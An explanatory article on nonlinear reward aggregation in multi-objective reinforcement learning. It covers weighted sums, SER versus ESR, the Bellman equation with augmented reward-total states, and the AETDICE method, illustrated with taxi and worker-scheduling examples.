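# Nonlinear reward aggregation in reinforcement learning and the policies it makes optimal

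## Vector rewards, policies and the limits of a weighted sum

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Many tasks have more than one kind of reward. A traffic controller should keep delays short and throughput high, and a taxi may have two districts to serve. The designer of such an agent has to choose an aggregator, a function that turns the several rewards into one number for the agent to maximise. The standard choice is linear aggregation, a sum with fixed weights. Nonlinear aggregation uses any other function, such as the product of the reward totals, the smallest total, or a score that depends on whether each total clears a threshold. The choice of aggregator determines which behaviour counts as best and how complicated a rule the agent needs in order to behave that way.

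### The decision problem

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each such transition. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that makes a difference for the future, according to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. A chess position with the side to move nearly meets this requirement, since how the players reached it hardly matters.

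Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) give a small example in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*. A robot taxi starts in neighbourhood A and has three time steps left before it must recharge. In each step it can serve a ride where it is or drive to the other neighbourhood, B. A ride in A gives a reward of (1, 0), a ride in B gives (0, 1), and driving between them gives (0, 0). The reward has two components because serving each neighbourhood is a separate objective.

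A trajectory is one complete run of states, actions and rewards, also called an episode if it ends. Its return vector is the entry-by-entry sum of its rewards. If the taxi never leaves A, its return vector is (3, 0). If it leaves, the drive takes one step and only two rides remain, so the return vector is (0, 2), (1, 1) or (2, 0), depending on when it goes.

Some tasks have no natural end, so the plain sum of their rewards may be infinite. The standard remedy is discounting, which uses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. A reward of 1 at every step forever then totals 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The taxi example ends after three steps, so it needs no discounting.

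A policy can produce different trajectories if the environment or the agent's own choices are random. The expected return is the average of the return vectors, with each trajectory weighted by its probability. With a single reward, the agent's goal is to choose a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

### Four kinds of policy

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Policies differ in how much information they can use and whether they can choose actions at random. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) sorts them into four classes, each containing the one before it.

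| Kind of policy | What the choice may depend on | A taxi example |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary deterministic | The current state, with one fixed action for each state | Serve rides wherever the taxi is |
| Stationary stochastic | The current state, possibly with a random draw | In A, toss a coin between serving and leaving; in B, serve |
| Time-dependent | The current state and the time step, possibly with a random draw | Serve at step one, drive at step two, serve at step three |
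| History-dependent | Everything that has happened so far, possibly with a random draw | Leave A as soon as one ride there has paid |

The simplest class of policies has practical advantages. A history-dependent policy may have to store the whole past, and random choices can be hard to defend. Grand-Clément asks how one would explain them to hospital practitioners. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) suggests that choosing a patient's treatment at random may be inappropriate.

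But no policy in the simplest class can reliably earn (1, 1). To earn it, the taxi has to serve a ride in A and then drive away the next time it is in A. Peng and colleagues point out that a policy that always takes the same action in the same place can't do this. A stationary policy that chooses actions at random does so only sometimes. If the taxi serves in A with probability q, leaves with probability 1 − q, and always serves in B, it earns (1, 1) with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4. A policy whose actions also depend on the time step can earn (1, 1) every time.

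### The Bellman equation and the sum behind it

With one reward, none of this extra machinery is needed, and the reason lies in a property of sums. The return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Averages respect this split, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. So if V(s) is the most that any policy can earn in expectation from state s, it satisfies the Bellman equation:

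V(s) = the maximum, over actions a, of E[r + γ·V(s′)]

Here r is the reward for the next step and s′ is the state that follows. The reward the agent has already earned adds the same constant to every option, so it does not affect which option is best. Roijers and colleagues stress that the equation explicitly relies on this additivity, and that most standard algorithms rely on the equation.

A stronger result follows, which Grand-Clément calls the "fundamental theorem" of the subject. In a discounted problem with finitely many states and actions, some stationary deterministic policy is at least as good as every other policy, including those with unlimited memory. Suppose any policy acts for one step from state s, and the run then stops and it receives V(s′) in place of future rewards. Its expected return is at most V(s), because V(s) is the maximum over actions. Randomising cannot raise this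 bound. As Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues explain in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026), the value of a random action is an average of the values of the fixed actions, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. The same bound holds if the policy acts for two steps before stopping, then three, and so on, while discounting shrinks the final term towards zero. Hence no policy has an expected return above V(s). A policy that always takes a maximising action achieves exactly V(s), and the choice of that action depends only on the current state.

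When the number of steps is fixed, as it is for the taxi, the time remaining can matter too. Grand-Clément therefore treats "in A with three steps left" and "in A with two steps left" as separate states. The theorem then holds for this enlarged problem, and a stationary policy in it is a time-dependent policy in the original one.

### Why a weighted sum is one reward in disguise

Suppose now that the rewards are vectors and the designer picks a weight for each objective. Write w for the list of weights and w·r for the weighted sum of a reward vector r. Multiplying by constants and adding can happen in either order, so

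w·E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] = E[w·r₁ + γ(w·r₂) + γ²(w·r₃) + …]

The left side applies the weights to the expected return vector. The right side is the expected return of an ordinary problem in which the reward at each step is the single number w·r. The two problems have the same best policies, so the previous argument still applies. Some stationary deterministic policy is optimal in the discounted setting, and any standard algorithm can search for it. Applying the weights to each step, to each trajectory or to the average over trajectories gives the same result. Other functions do not in general have this property.

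This convenience helps explain why linear aggregation is, according to *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), the most common method for learning with several objectives. It is also clearly the right method for some tasks. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine that produces several minerals, where the weights are the prices per kilo and the weighted sum is what the output will sell for.

A weighted sum, however, trades one reward for another at a fixed rate. The recycling robot in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* receives a reward of 1 for each can it collects and −3 each time its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Each rescue therefore cancels three cans, whether it is the first that day or the twentieth. No fixed weights on these totals can express the view that the twentieth rescue is worse than the first, or that a neighbourhood's first taxi ride matters more than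 its third.

### The option that no weights select

Pareto dominance gives a minimal test for which return vectors a sensible designer might want. One policy dominates another if its expected return is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal within a class if no policy in that class dominates it, and the return vectors of all such policies make up the Pareto front. For the taxi, (3, 0) dominates (2, 0). No deterministic policy dominates (3, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2), so these three form the front among deterministic policies.

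Peng and colleagues observe that no choice of weights makes the taxi prefer the balanced outcome (1, 1). Let the weight on A be w and the weight on B be 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1. (Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so making them add up to 1 loses nothing.) The three options then score as follows:

- (3, 0) scores 3w.
- (1, 1) scores w + (1 − w) = 1.
- (0, 2) scores 2(1 − w).

For (1, 1) to do at least as well as (3, 0), 1 ≥ 3w must hold, so w can be at most 1/3. For it to do at least as well as (0, 2), 1 ≥ 2 − 2w must hold, so w must be at least 1/2. No w meets both conditions, so no weighting makes (1, 1) optimal. The best option is (0, 2) when w is below 2/5 and (3, 0) when w is above 2/5. At exactly 2/5 these two tie at 6/5, and (1, 1) still scores only 1. Tuning the weights more finely would not help, since the taxi switches directly from serving one neighbourhood to serving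 the other.

Nonlinear aggregators can select (1, 1). The product of the two totals is 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for the other two. The Tchebycheff function weights each objective's shortfall from an ideal and penalises the largest weighted shortfall. (The version in Roijers and colleagues adds a very small term that mainly breaks ties.) Take (3, 2) as the ideal, with weights 2/5 and 3/5, the same weights at which the linear score was tied. The largest weighted shortfall is 4/5 for (1, 1) and 6/5 for each of the others, so (1, 1) wins. More generally, Roijers and colleagues report that for every Pareto-optimal policy there are weights that make it best under the Tchebycheff function.

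### What the convex hull adds

There is a geometric way to see why the weights fail. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all weighted averages of them; for points on a sheet of paper, it is the region inside a string pulled tight around them. Maximising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line across the sheet in a fixed direction until it last touches the region. The line can come to rest on a corner or along an edge, but never at a point in the interior. The taxi's outcome (1, 1) lies just inside the edge that runs from (3, 0) to (0, 2). (Papers on multiple objectives often use "convex hull" more narrowly, for the policies that are best under some weights. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines it in that way.)

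An agent that can randomize between policies can achieve any weighted average of their expected returns. Grand-Clément proves that in the discounted setting, with the same transition probabilities for all objectives, the achievable expected returns are exactly the convex hull of the returns of the stationary deterministic policies. The proof uses the occupancy measure, a discounted count of how often a policy takes each action in each state. He also proves that every policy that is Pareto-optimal when randomized policies are included maximizes a weighted sum of the objectives for some strictly positive weights.

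This is consistent with the taxi example. A taxi that tosses a fair coin at the start, then serves only A on heads and only B on tails, has an expected return of (1.5, 1), which dominates (1, 1). The balanced outcome is therefore no longer Pareto optimal once random policies are allowed, although it is Pareto optimal among deterministic ones. Pareto optimality always depends on the class of policies being compared. Roijers and colleagues adapt a case from White (1982) with a single state and three actions, which give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step. Repeating the third action is Pareto optimal among stationary deterministic policies. But a time-dependent policy that alternates between the first two actions does better on both objectives whenever γ is above 1/2. At γ = 0.9, alternating returns about (15.8, 14.2), compared with (10, 10) for repeating the third action.

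Allowing a coin toss only partly fixes the weighted sum. At w = 2/5, every point on the edge between (3, 0) and (0, 2) scores 6/5, so the fair coin is optimal, but so is serving A alone. If the weight changes even slightly, the coin is no longer optimal. No choice of weights makes (1.5, 1) the only optimum, so a designer who wants it in particular needs a different function. It is also not obvious that the designer should want (1.5, 1), because on any given day the coin leaves one neighbourhood with no rides. Whether that counts against the coin depends on whether one scores the average of the return vectors (the scalarised expected return, or SER) or each trajectory separately (the expected scalarised return, or ESR).

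When the aggregator is nonlinear, there is no longer a guarantee that some stationary deterministic policy is optimal. The best policy may need randomness, or memory that lets its choices depend on more than the current state, and for some aggregators it needs both.

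## Where the aggregator is applied: each step, each trajectory or the average

The coin-tossing taxi can count as good or bad, depending on whether the designer applies the aggregator before or after averaging over trajectories. The designer can also apply the aggregator to each step's reward, before summing the rewards over the trajectory.

Write u for the aggregator, r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on for the reward vectors of successive steps, and R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … for the return vector. A policy then has three possible scores:

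- Per-step aggregation: E[u(r₁) + γu(r₂) + γ²u(r₃) + …]
- Expected scalarised return (ESR): E[u(R)]
- Scalarised expected return (SER): u(E[R])

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes per-step aggregation as the default in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the designer combines everything that matters into one number at each step. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* reports that multi-objective researchers mostly use SER, while game theorists mostly use ESR. As late as 2014, Roijers and colleagues wrote in their survey that they knew of no work on multi-objective decision processes that used ESR.

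The three scores agree for a weighted sum, as Dornheim notes in *gTLO* (2022), but adding even a constant makes them differ. If u adds 1 to the weighted sum, ESR and SER both rise by 1 for every policy, but the per-step score rises by 1 at every step, which favours policies with longer episodes.

### Jensen's inequality

A function is concave if its value at the average of two points is at least the average of its values at those points. The minimum of several totals is concave, and so is their geometric mean when no total is negative. Jensen's inequality extends the definition from two points to any probability distribution:

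E[u(R)] ≤ u(E[R])

For a concave aggregator, a policy's ESR is never above its SER. The two are equal if every trajectory has the same return vector. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) reverses the inequality because it minimises a convex cost. In both cases, averaging before applying the function makes a policy look at least as good as averaging afterwards.

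The inequality compares two scores of the same policy and doesn't by itself determine which policy is best. The two scores can rank policies differently because the gap between them depends on the policy. The gap is zero for a policy whose outcome never varies and can be large for one whose outcome varies between extremes.

The place of per-step aggregation in this order depends on the aggregator. With the geometric mean or the minimum, the per-step score can't exceed ESR, because a step that is good for one objective and a step that is good for another score higher when their rewards are added before aggregation. With the square root of a single reward, the per-step score can't be lower than ESR. For example, four rewards of 1 score 4 when the square root is applied at each step, but only 2 when it is applied to their total.

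### Three verdicts on one taxi

Where the aggregator is applied can make a large difference when it is Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the totals. With two neighbourhoods, Nash welfare is the square root of the product of their ride totals.

| Policy | Return vector | Per-step | ESR | SER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve only A | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One ride in each neighbourhood | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
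| Fair coin between serving only A and only B | (3, 0) or (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1.22 |

Under SER the coin is optimal. Its average return vector is (1.5, 1), which scores √1.5, or about 1.22. A coin that serves A with probability p has the average (3p, 2 − 2p), whose product 6p(1 − p) peaks at p = 1/2. Under ESR the coin scores 0, because every possible day leaves one neighbourhood with a return of 0, and the balanced trip is best. Per-step aggregation gives every policy 0, since no single step contains a ride in both neighbourhoods, so a taxi that serves no one ties with all the others.

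The uncertainty can come from the environment even when the policy is deterministic. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, the agent chooses between two actions, and always choosing either one is a deterministic policy. The risky action leads with equal probability to a state that gives reward (3, 0) at every step or to one that gives (0, 3) at every step. The safe action always leads to a state that gives (1, 1) at every step. The aggregator is the product of the two discounted totals. At γ = 0.9, the risky action scores about 182 under SER but 0 under ESR, while the safe action scores 81 under both.

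Under ESR, the designer must choose a scale as well as an order of preference. Under SER, maximising the geometric mean, the product or the sum of logarithms leads to the same policy, because all three put return vectors in the same order. Under ESR, they can lead to different policies. Suppose one policy always returns (3, 3) and another returns (1, 1) or (7, 7) with equal probability. The variable policy has the higher average geometric mean (4 against 3), but the steady policy has the higher average sum of logarithms (about 2.20 against 1.95). "Nash welfare" is therefore a complete specification under ESR only if its form is stated.

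### Which placement fits which situation

The standard case for ESR is a patient who has one course of treatment and lives with its outcome, whatever the average over other patients. To decide whether ESR fits, Roijers and colleagues ask whether return accumulates across episodes, for example because the same user runs the policy each time. Health does not accumulate across patients, so ESR remains the better fit even for a hospital that uses the same treatment policy thousands of times. The hospital's drug bill does accumulate, so the average is a sensible figure for that objective. The right place to apply the aggregator can therefore differ between objectives, even under a single policy.

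Mertens and colleagues illustrate SER with a company that processes large numbers of video-editing jobs every day and cares about its average power use, throughput and delay. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* considers a daily commute under two employers. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones, and SER is suitable. If the employer fines every late arrival, no early day makes up for a late one, and the commuter needs ESR. The commute is repeated equally often in both cases, so the choice between SER and ESR depends on whether a good run compensates for a bad one.

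*Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) points out that accumulation across runs here means summing or averaging the rewards. An investor's yearly gains multiply instead, so even many years of investing don't justify scoring the average yearly change. A 50% gain followed by a 50% loss leaves 75% of the money, although the average change is zero.

Many services run more than once but not thousands of times. Mutti and colleagues treat this middle ground by averaging over a batch of n runs, applying the function to the batch average, and then taking the expectation. (Their function takes the frequencies of visited states, but a return vector is a weighted sum of such frequencies, so the argument carries over.) A batch of one gives ESR, and as n grows the score approaches SER. For the taxi with a fresh coin toss each day, the Nash welfare of the batch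 average works out as follows:

| Days in the batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| One ride in each neighbourhood | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The coin overtakes the balanced trip on the fifth day, so it is better if residents judge the service by the week but useless if they judge it by the day. Mutti and colleagues prove that the loss from optimising for infinitely many runs when only n will happen is, with high probability, at most of order 1/√n. The loss can be large when there is only one run, as in their example of a robot that trains in a simulator and then has a single real run.

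Even with an infinite horizon, the objective can take a different value for a single run than for the average over many runs. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) shows this with a counterexample to a suggestion by Mutti and colleagues that the difference would fade when the horizon is infinite. The agent makes one choice at the start and then stays forever in one of two states. The objective, which is to be minimized, is the sum of the squared shares of discounted time in each state, so an even spread is best. If the agent chooses at random with equal probability and γ is 0.9, the objective is 0.415 for the average over runs but 0.82 for any single run, because each run stays in the state chosen at the start.

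Per-step aggregation suits harm that happens in a single moment. Mertens and colleagues describe a car that hits an obstacle. The risk of injury rises faster than the force of the impact, and many gentle bumps don't add up to one violent crash. Adding up the forces before applying the injury curve would treat the bumps as equivalent to the crash.

But the length of "one step" is arbitrary unless the designer ties it to something real. If the taxi received its reward once per three-step shift instead of once per ride, its per-step score would be identical to ESR, and the balanced trip's score would rise from 0 to 1 even though the rides were the same. The step has to match the period over which the harm happens, and some problems have more than one relevant period. Radiation therapy, another example from Mertens and colleagues, has to limit the damage to healthy organs in each session and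 also deliver enough total dose to kill the tumour.

### Toxic work on three timescales

Mertens and colleagues built a small scheduling problem to show what happens when several timescales matter at once. Each day of a 30-day episode, a company assigns three workers to three toxic tasks, one worker per task. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity (70, 25 or 10) times one minus the worker's skill (0.75, 0.60 or 0.20), plus some noise. On the most toxic task, the most skilled worker takes in about 17.5 units a day and the least skilled about 56. Each worker's dose is a separate objective, and the aim is to keep all three low.

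Each worker's utility is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that here falls from 1 to 0 as the dose passes a threshold of 25 units for a day or 400 for a month. The aggregator adds up the three workers' utilities. Per-step aggregation uses the daily curve. ESR applies the monthly curve to the dose in a particular month, and SER applies it to the long-run average monthly dose. A fourth, combined criterion multiplies the other three scores. Mertens and colleagues trained a policy for each criterion.

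| Criterion | Schedule that the agent learned |
|---|---|
| Per-step | Workers mostly stay on the task that matches their skill |
| ESR | Workers rotate, and all three monthly doses end up near 400 |
| SER | The two more skilled workers rotate and stay below 400; the least skilled takes much more |
| All three multiplied | The least skilled worker gets the most toxic task, even more often than under SER |

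Mertens and colleagues conclude that the company needs more staff or better protection, which an employer who looked only at the ESR or per-step schedule might miss. Arithmetic supports their conclusion. If we divide each worker's daily dose by one minus that worker's skill, the three results add up to 105 however the work is assigned. The lowest dose all three can share is therefore about 13.5 a day, or 406 a month, so every possible schedule gives at least one worker an expected monthly dose above 400.

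Wherever the designer applies a sigmoid aggregator, its shape means that sacrificing one worker can be the better policy. Mertens and colleagues expected that long-term exposure would call for spreading the dose as evenly as possible. This holds while everyone is below the threshold, where the curve is concave. Far above the threshold the curve is nearly flat, so another 500 units for someone already at 1,000 barely change its output.

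The experiment is weak evidence about the criteria themselves. It uses one toy problem and three random seeds, and Mertens and colleagues present it only as an illustration. Each criterion also had its own learning algorithm. The combined criterion used an evolution strategy, a heuristic that tries random changes to the policy and moves towards those that score well, but isn't guaranteed to reach the best policy.

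Judging by the published formulas, some of the learned schedules seem far from optimal. With the noise set to zero, ESR and SER are equal for any fixed schedule. Leaving the least skilled worker on the most toxic task all month, with the most skilled on the middle one, scores 1.98 on the monthly utility. Keeping each worker on the task that matches their skill scores 1.92, and equal doses of 406 score only about 1.4. The ESR agent levelled the doses, so it missed a much better score, and it probably differed from the SER agent more because of the algorithms than because of the criteria. Under the combined criterion, the product is about 10.9 if workers keep to their matching tasks and 7.9 if the company sacrifices the least skilled, so the sacrifice that the agent learned is not optimal. Only the per-step agent learned the schedule that is best by its own formula.

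The argument for combining timescales doesn't depend on these runs, because a schedule can respect the daily limit and still break the monthly one. The most skilled worker, if always assigned the most toxic task, stays under 25 a day but takes in 525 a month.

### One formula for both levels

Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, place ESR and SER in a single family, which they call aggregation-expectation-transformation:

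score = G(E[F(R)])

F maps each trajectory's return vector to a list of utilities. The expectation averages each utility over trajectories, and G combines the averages into one number. If F leaves the return vector unchanged, the score is SER with G as the aggregator. If G adds up its inputs, the score is ESR. If both are linear, the score is the ordinary weighted sum. This form also covers per-step aggregation if the designer appends u(r) to the reward vector and lets it accumulate like any other reward.

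The case where both functions are nonlinear is new. A company might want no customer to wait very long and also want a good balance between its average performance in two regions. The limit on waiting belongs inside the expectation and the balance between regions outside it. *AETDICE* argues more generally that if the designer adds up several expected utilities, an optimiser can leave the lowest of them low, and that a concave G penalises this.

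ESR also can't express some familiar quantities, such as variance. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that ESR deals only with expected utilities. Variance is the expected square of the return minus the square of the expected return, so it needs a function outside the average as well as one inside. G(E[F(R)]) can express it. However, Kim and colleagues require G to be concave, which it isn't for a variance penalty, so their algorithm doesn't cover this case.

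The algorithm, also called AETDICE, learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. It first replaces the reward at each step with the amount by which that step increases F of the running total. These increases add up to F(R) by the end. On the balanced taxi trip with Nash welfare, the ride in A and the drive each get a reward of 0, and the ride in B gets 1 because it raises the running total from (1, 0) to (1, 1). Plain per-step aggregation gives the ride in B a reward of 0. AETDICE requires the agent to know the running total, which becomes part of an augmented state.

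With these new rewards, each expected utility is a weighted sum over the policy's occupancy measure. A concave G then makes the problem concave in the occupancy measure, even if F is not concave, so any local optimum is also global. AETDICE searches for the best occupancy measure, with a penalty for departing from the recorded data. Then it trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that the solution uses more often. The search uses a separate variable for the expected utilities, because applying G directly to the average of a small sample would introduce a bias, again by Jensen's inequality.

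Kim and colleagues tested the method on a larger taxi problem with two passenger groups and 50 steps per episode. The agent trained for ESR served both groups within each episode. The agent trained for SER served only one group per episode and switched between them at random, much like the coin in the small example. On a logarithmic scale, the ESR agent scored higher under ESR (1.20 against 0.11), and the SER agent scored higher under SER (1.80 against 1.13).

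The main test of nonlinearity at both levels used a simulated four-legged robot with two objectives, moving in one direction and moving at right angles to it. F was exponential, which rewards a run that specialises in one direction. G was a sum of logarithms, which rewards balance between the two expected utilities. The trained robot went in a single direction on each run and divided its runs between the two directions. AETDICE scored 13.69 and the next-best method 13.05, averaged over five seeds. Because G is logarithmic, this difference corresponds to a product of the two expected utilities nearly twice as large.

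AETDICE's lead was smaller elsewhere. With data from less skilled robots, it scored 12.96 and the runner-up 12.87. On a two-legged walker with expert data, the scores were 13.87 and 13.78, a difference well within the spread between seeds. None of the rival methods had trained on the combined objective, so the comparison is good evidence that an agent optimised for a weighted sum, ESR or SER can fall well short on an objective that is nonlinear at both levels, but weaker evidence that AETDICE is the best way to optimise such an objective. For ESR alone, a standard single-reward algorithm with the same transformed rewards outscored AETDICE by 7.20 to 6.79 in a maze with three goals.

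The method also needs more varied data than usual, because the data has to cover different running totals as well as different states. In a small grid world with three objectives, 30 random trajectories covered only 32% of the reachable combinations of state, running total and time. With this data, AETDICE closed 68% of the gap between the policy that produced the data and the best possible policy. Kim and colleagues partly fixed the coverage problem by copying each recorded transition to other running totals, which is valid because the total doesn't affect how the state changes. This raised coverage to 74%, and AETDICE then closed 80% of the gap.

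## Why scoring whole trajectories makes past reward matter

The return vector that ESR scores includes the reward earned before the current step, so if the aggregator is nonlinear, the best next action can depend on that past reward. An agent trained for ESR therefore generally needs something like a running total of its rewards in the state, which AETDICE includes.

### How the Bellman equation breaks

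Peng and colleagues illustrate the problem by scoring a trajectory as the product of its two reward totals. An agent must choose between a future that adds (1, 1) to those totals and one that adds (10, 0). If it has received no reward so far, (1, 1) is better, because the products are 1 and 0. If it has already received (0, 10), the final totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), and their products are 11 and 100, so (10, 0) is much better.

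With accumulated reward (x, y), choosing (1, 1) gives the product (x + 1)(y + 1) and choosing (10, 0) gives (x + 10)y, which is larger exactly when 9y > x + 1. An agent that has accumulated (100, 10) should therefore go back to choosing (1, 1), because its first total is already so high that ten more units add little in proportion.

The ordinary Bellman equation gives each state a single number, V(s). That is enough for a weighted sum, where past reward adds the same constant to every option, but not for the product of the totals. Any fixed ranking of the two futures is wrong either for the agent with nothing or for the agent with (0, 10). (There are exceptions among nonlinear functions, such as an exponential utility of a single return, where past reward only multiplies every option's score by the same factor.)

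### What forgetting can cost

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which an agent without memory loses almost all of the possible score. The environment first picks one of n users uniformly at random and gives that user a reward of 1. The agent then reaches the same state whichever user was picked. There it chooses one user to leave out, and every other user receives a reward of 1. The score is the Nash welfare of the n users' total rewards.

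If the agent leaves out the user who already has 1, everyone finishes with 1 and Nash welfare is 1. If it leaves out anyone else, that person finishes with 0 and so does Nash welfare. A stationary policy leaves out user i with some fixed probability pᵢ, whoever received the first payment. Its ESR is therefore

(1/n)·p₁ + (1/n)·p₂ + … + (1/n)·pₙ = 1/n

because the probabilities add up to 1. Every stationary policy gets exactly 1/n, whether or not it randomises, while a policy that remembers the first payment gets 1. With ten users the scores are 0.1 and 1, and the ratio grows with the number of users. Knowing the time step was enough for the taxi to serve both neighbourhoods, but it is no help here, since the agent always makes its choice at the same step.

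The loss disappears under SER. If the agent leaves out a user uniformly at random, each user expects 1/n from the first payment and 1 − 1/n from the second, for a total of 1. The SER is then 1, the same as for the policy with memory.

### Adding the totals to the state

The remedy is to treat "in this state with these totals" as a state in its own right. Suppose a run lasts T steps and t of them are left. Let R be the accumulated reward, and let V(s, R, t) be the highest expected final score that any policy can reach from there. Peng and colleagues prove that this function satisfies an extended Bellman equation. When no steps are left,

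V(s, R, 0) = u(R)

and before that,

V(s, R, t) = the maximum, over actions a, of E[V(s′, R + γ^(T−t)·r, t − 1)]

Here r is the reward vector for taking action a in state s. Its discount is γ^(T−t) because T − t steps have already passed. The ordinary equation adds the next reward to the value of the next state as a separate term, whereas this one adds it to the running total and applies the aggregator to that total only at the end.

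Peng and colleagues prove the equation by induction on the time left. With no steps left, there is nothing to choose, and the score is u(R). Now assume the equation is correct for t − 1 steps. With t steps left, the agent takes an action, the environment moves to some s′, and the best score from there is V(s′, R + γ^(T−t)·r, t − 1) by assumption. The action's value is the average of these scores over the possible next states. As with a single reward, choosing at random among actions can't beat the best of them, so under ESR there is always a deterministic optimal policy, though it may need memory.

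The agent can forget everything about its past except its reward totals. If two trajectories reach the same state by different routes, with the same totals and the same time left, any plan for the remaining steps gives both the same probabilities of future rewards, because transitions depend only on the current state and action. Those rewards are added to the same totals, so the final return vectors have the same distribution, and every aggregator gives both trajectories the same expected score.

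In the equation, the taxi's best action can depend on the rewards it has already collected, even when its location and the time left are the same. Suppose the aggregator is the product and the taxi is in A with two steps left. If its reward totals are (1, 0), it should drive to B and serve a ride there, which gives (1, 1) and a product of 1, since staying would give 0. If it has come from B with totals of (0, 1), it should stay and serve twice, which gives (2, 1) and a product of 2.

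The best action also depends on the time left. With one step left, a taxi in A that holds (3, 1) should serve there, because (4, 1) has product 4 and driving away leaves the product at 3. With two steps left, it should drive to B and serve there, because (3, 2) has product 6, while two more rides in A would give (5, 1), which has product 5.

With discounting, the best action can depend on when the agent chooses, even if the choice takes a single step. In a simplified version of an example from Peng and colleagues, the aggregator adds the first reward total to the square of the second, and the agent has received no reward yet. One action gives rewards of (1, 2), the other gives (2, 0), and the run then ends. If the agent chooses immediately, the actions score 5 and 2, respectively. If it chooses so late that rewards are discounted to a fifth of their value, they score 0.36 and 0.40, so the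 second action becomes the better choice.

For tasks without a natural end, Peng and colleagues stop the run once discounting has made the remaining rewards negligible. With two objectives, rewards between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.99, the return vector is within 0.1 of its final value after 725 steps.

Their analysis also assumes that the state and action determine the reward exactly. With a weighted sum, an agent can replace a random reward with its average. Under ESR this can be a serious mistake. If the aggregator is the product, a total reward that is (2, 0) or (0, 2) with equal probability always scores 0, while its average, (1, 1), scores 1.

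### Turning the final score into step-by-step rewards

The augmented state also allows a designer to use standard single-reward algorithms, with the transformed rewards that Kim and colleagues use in AETDICE. Write R₀ for the totals at the start (all zero) and R₁, R₂, …, R_T for the totals after each step. The reward for step k is

u(Rₖ) − u(Rₖ₋₁)

that is, the aggregator of accumulated plus new reward, minus the aggregator of accumulated reward. Over a whole run the rewards add up to

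[u(R₁) − u(R₀)] + [u(R₂) − u(R₁)] + … + [u(R_T) − u(R_T₋₁)] = u(R_T) − u(R₀)

Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel in a telescoping sum. This leaves the score of the complete trajectory minus a constant, which Kim and colleagues remove by setting the first reward to u(R₁). An algorithm that maximises the expected sum of these rewards therefore maximises ESR.

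In the product example, an agent that holds (0, 10) receives 100 for choosing (10, 0) and 11 for choosing (1, 1). An agent that holds nothing receives 0 for the first choice and 1 for the second. If u is linear, a reward r changes u by w·r regardless of the totals, so the augmented state is unnecessary.

The intermediate values cancel only if the learning algorithm adds up the new rewards without discounting them by γ, γ² and so on. Any discounting in the original problem belongs inside the running totals. The aggregator also has to be finite at every step. A sum of logarithms is minus infinity whenever any objective's total is zero, so in their experiments Fan and colleagues add a small constant to each total before taking the logarithm.

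One could instead give the whole score as a reward at the end of the run, as some earlier work did. The best policies would be the same, but the agent would get no feedback until then. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with a single return. It credits Bäuerle and Ott (2011) with adding the cumulative reward to the state to optimise a risk measure, and notes that rewards in the augmented problem are sparse, which makes it hard to work out which earlier actions contributed to the outcome. Telescoping rewards often help, but with the product they are all zero until every objective has received something.

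### What the agent has to observe

An agent that can't observe its reward totals, or work them out from what it does observe, can't in general act optimally under ESR. More training won't help, because situations with different totals can look identical to the agent but call for different actions. Fan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that buys groceries for a household whose members like different desserts. Which dessert it should buy this week depends on who got their favourite in earlier weeks, and the assistant can't tell that from what it sees in the shop.

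How much memory a policy needs also depends on how the designer describes the environment. Mertens and colleagues point out that memory can always be encoded into the state. If the taxi displays a count of the rides in each neighbourhood, and the designer includes that count in the state, the best policy is stationary. Some aggregators need only part of the totals. If the score depends only on whether each total reaches a target, an agent with non-negative rewards can stop tracking a total once it reaches its target.

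An ordinary agent needs rewards to learn, but its finished policy can run without them. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out that a policy on augmented states needs rewards for as long as it runs, because the state includes their running total. If the rewards came from human ratings or laboratory sensors, someone has to keep supplying them. The paper discusses using a learned model of the rewards as a substitute. Such a model is accurate enough if each transition always gives the same reward. But if the rewards are random, a model that predicts their average doesn't track the total actually received in a particular run, which is what ESR scores.

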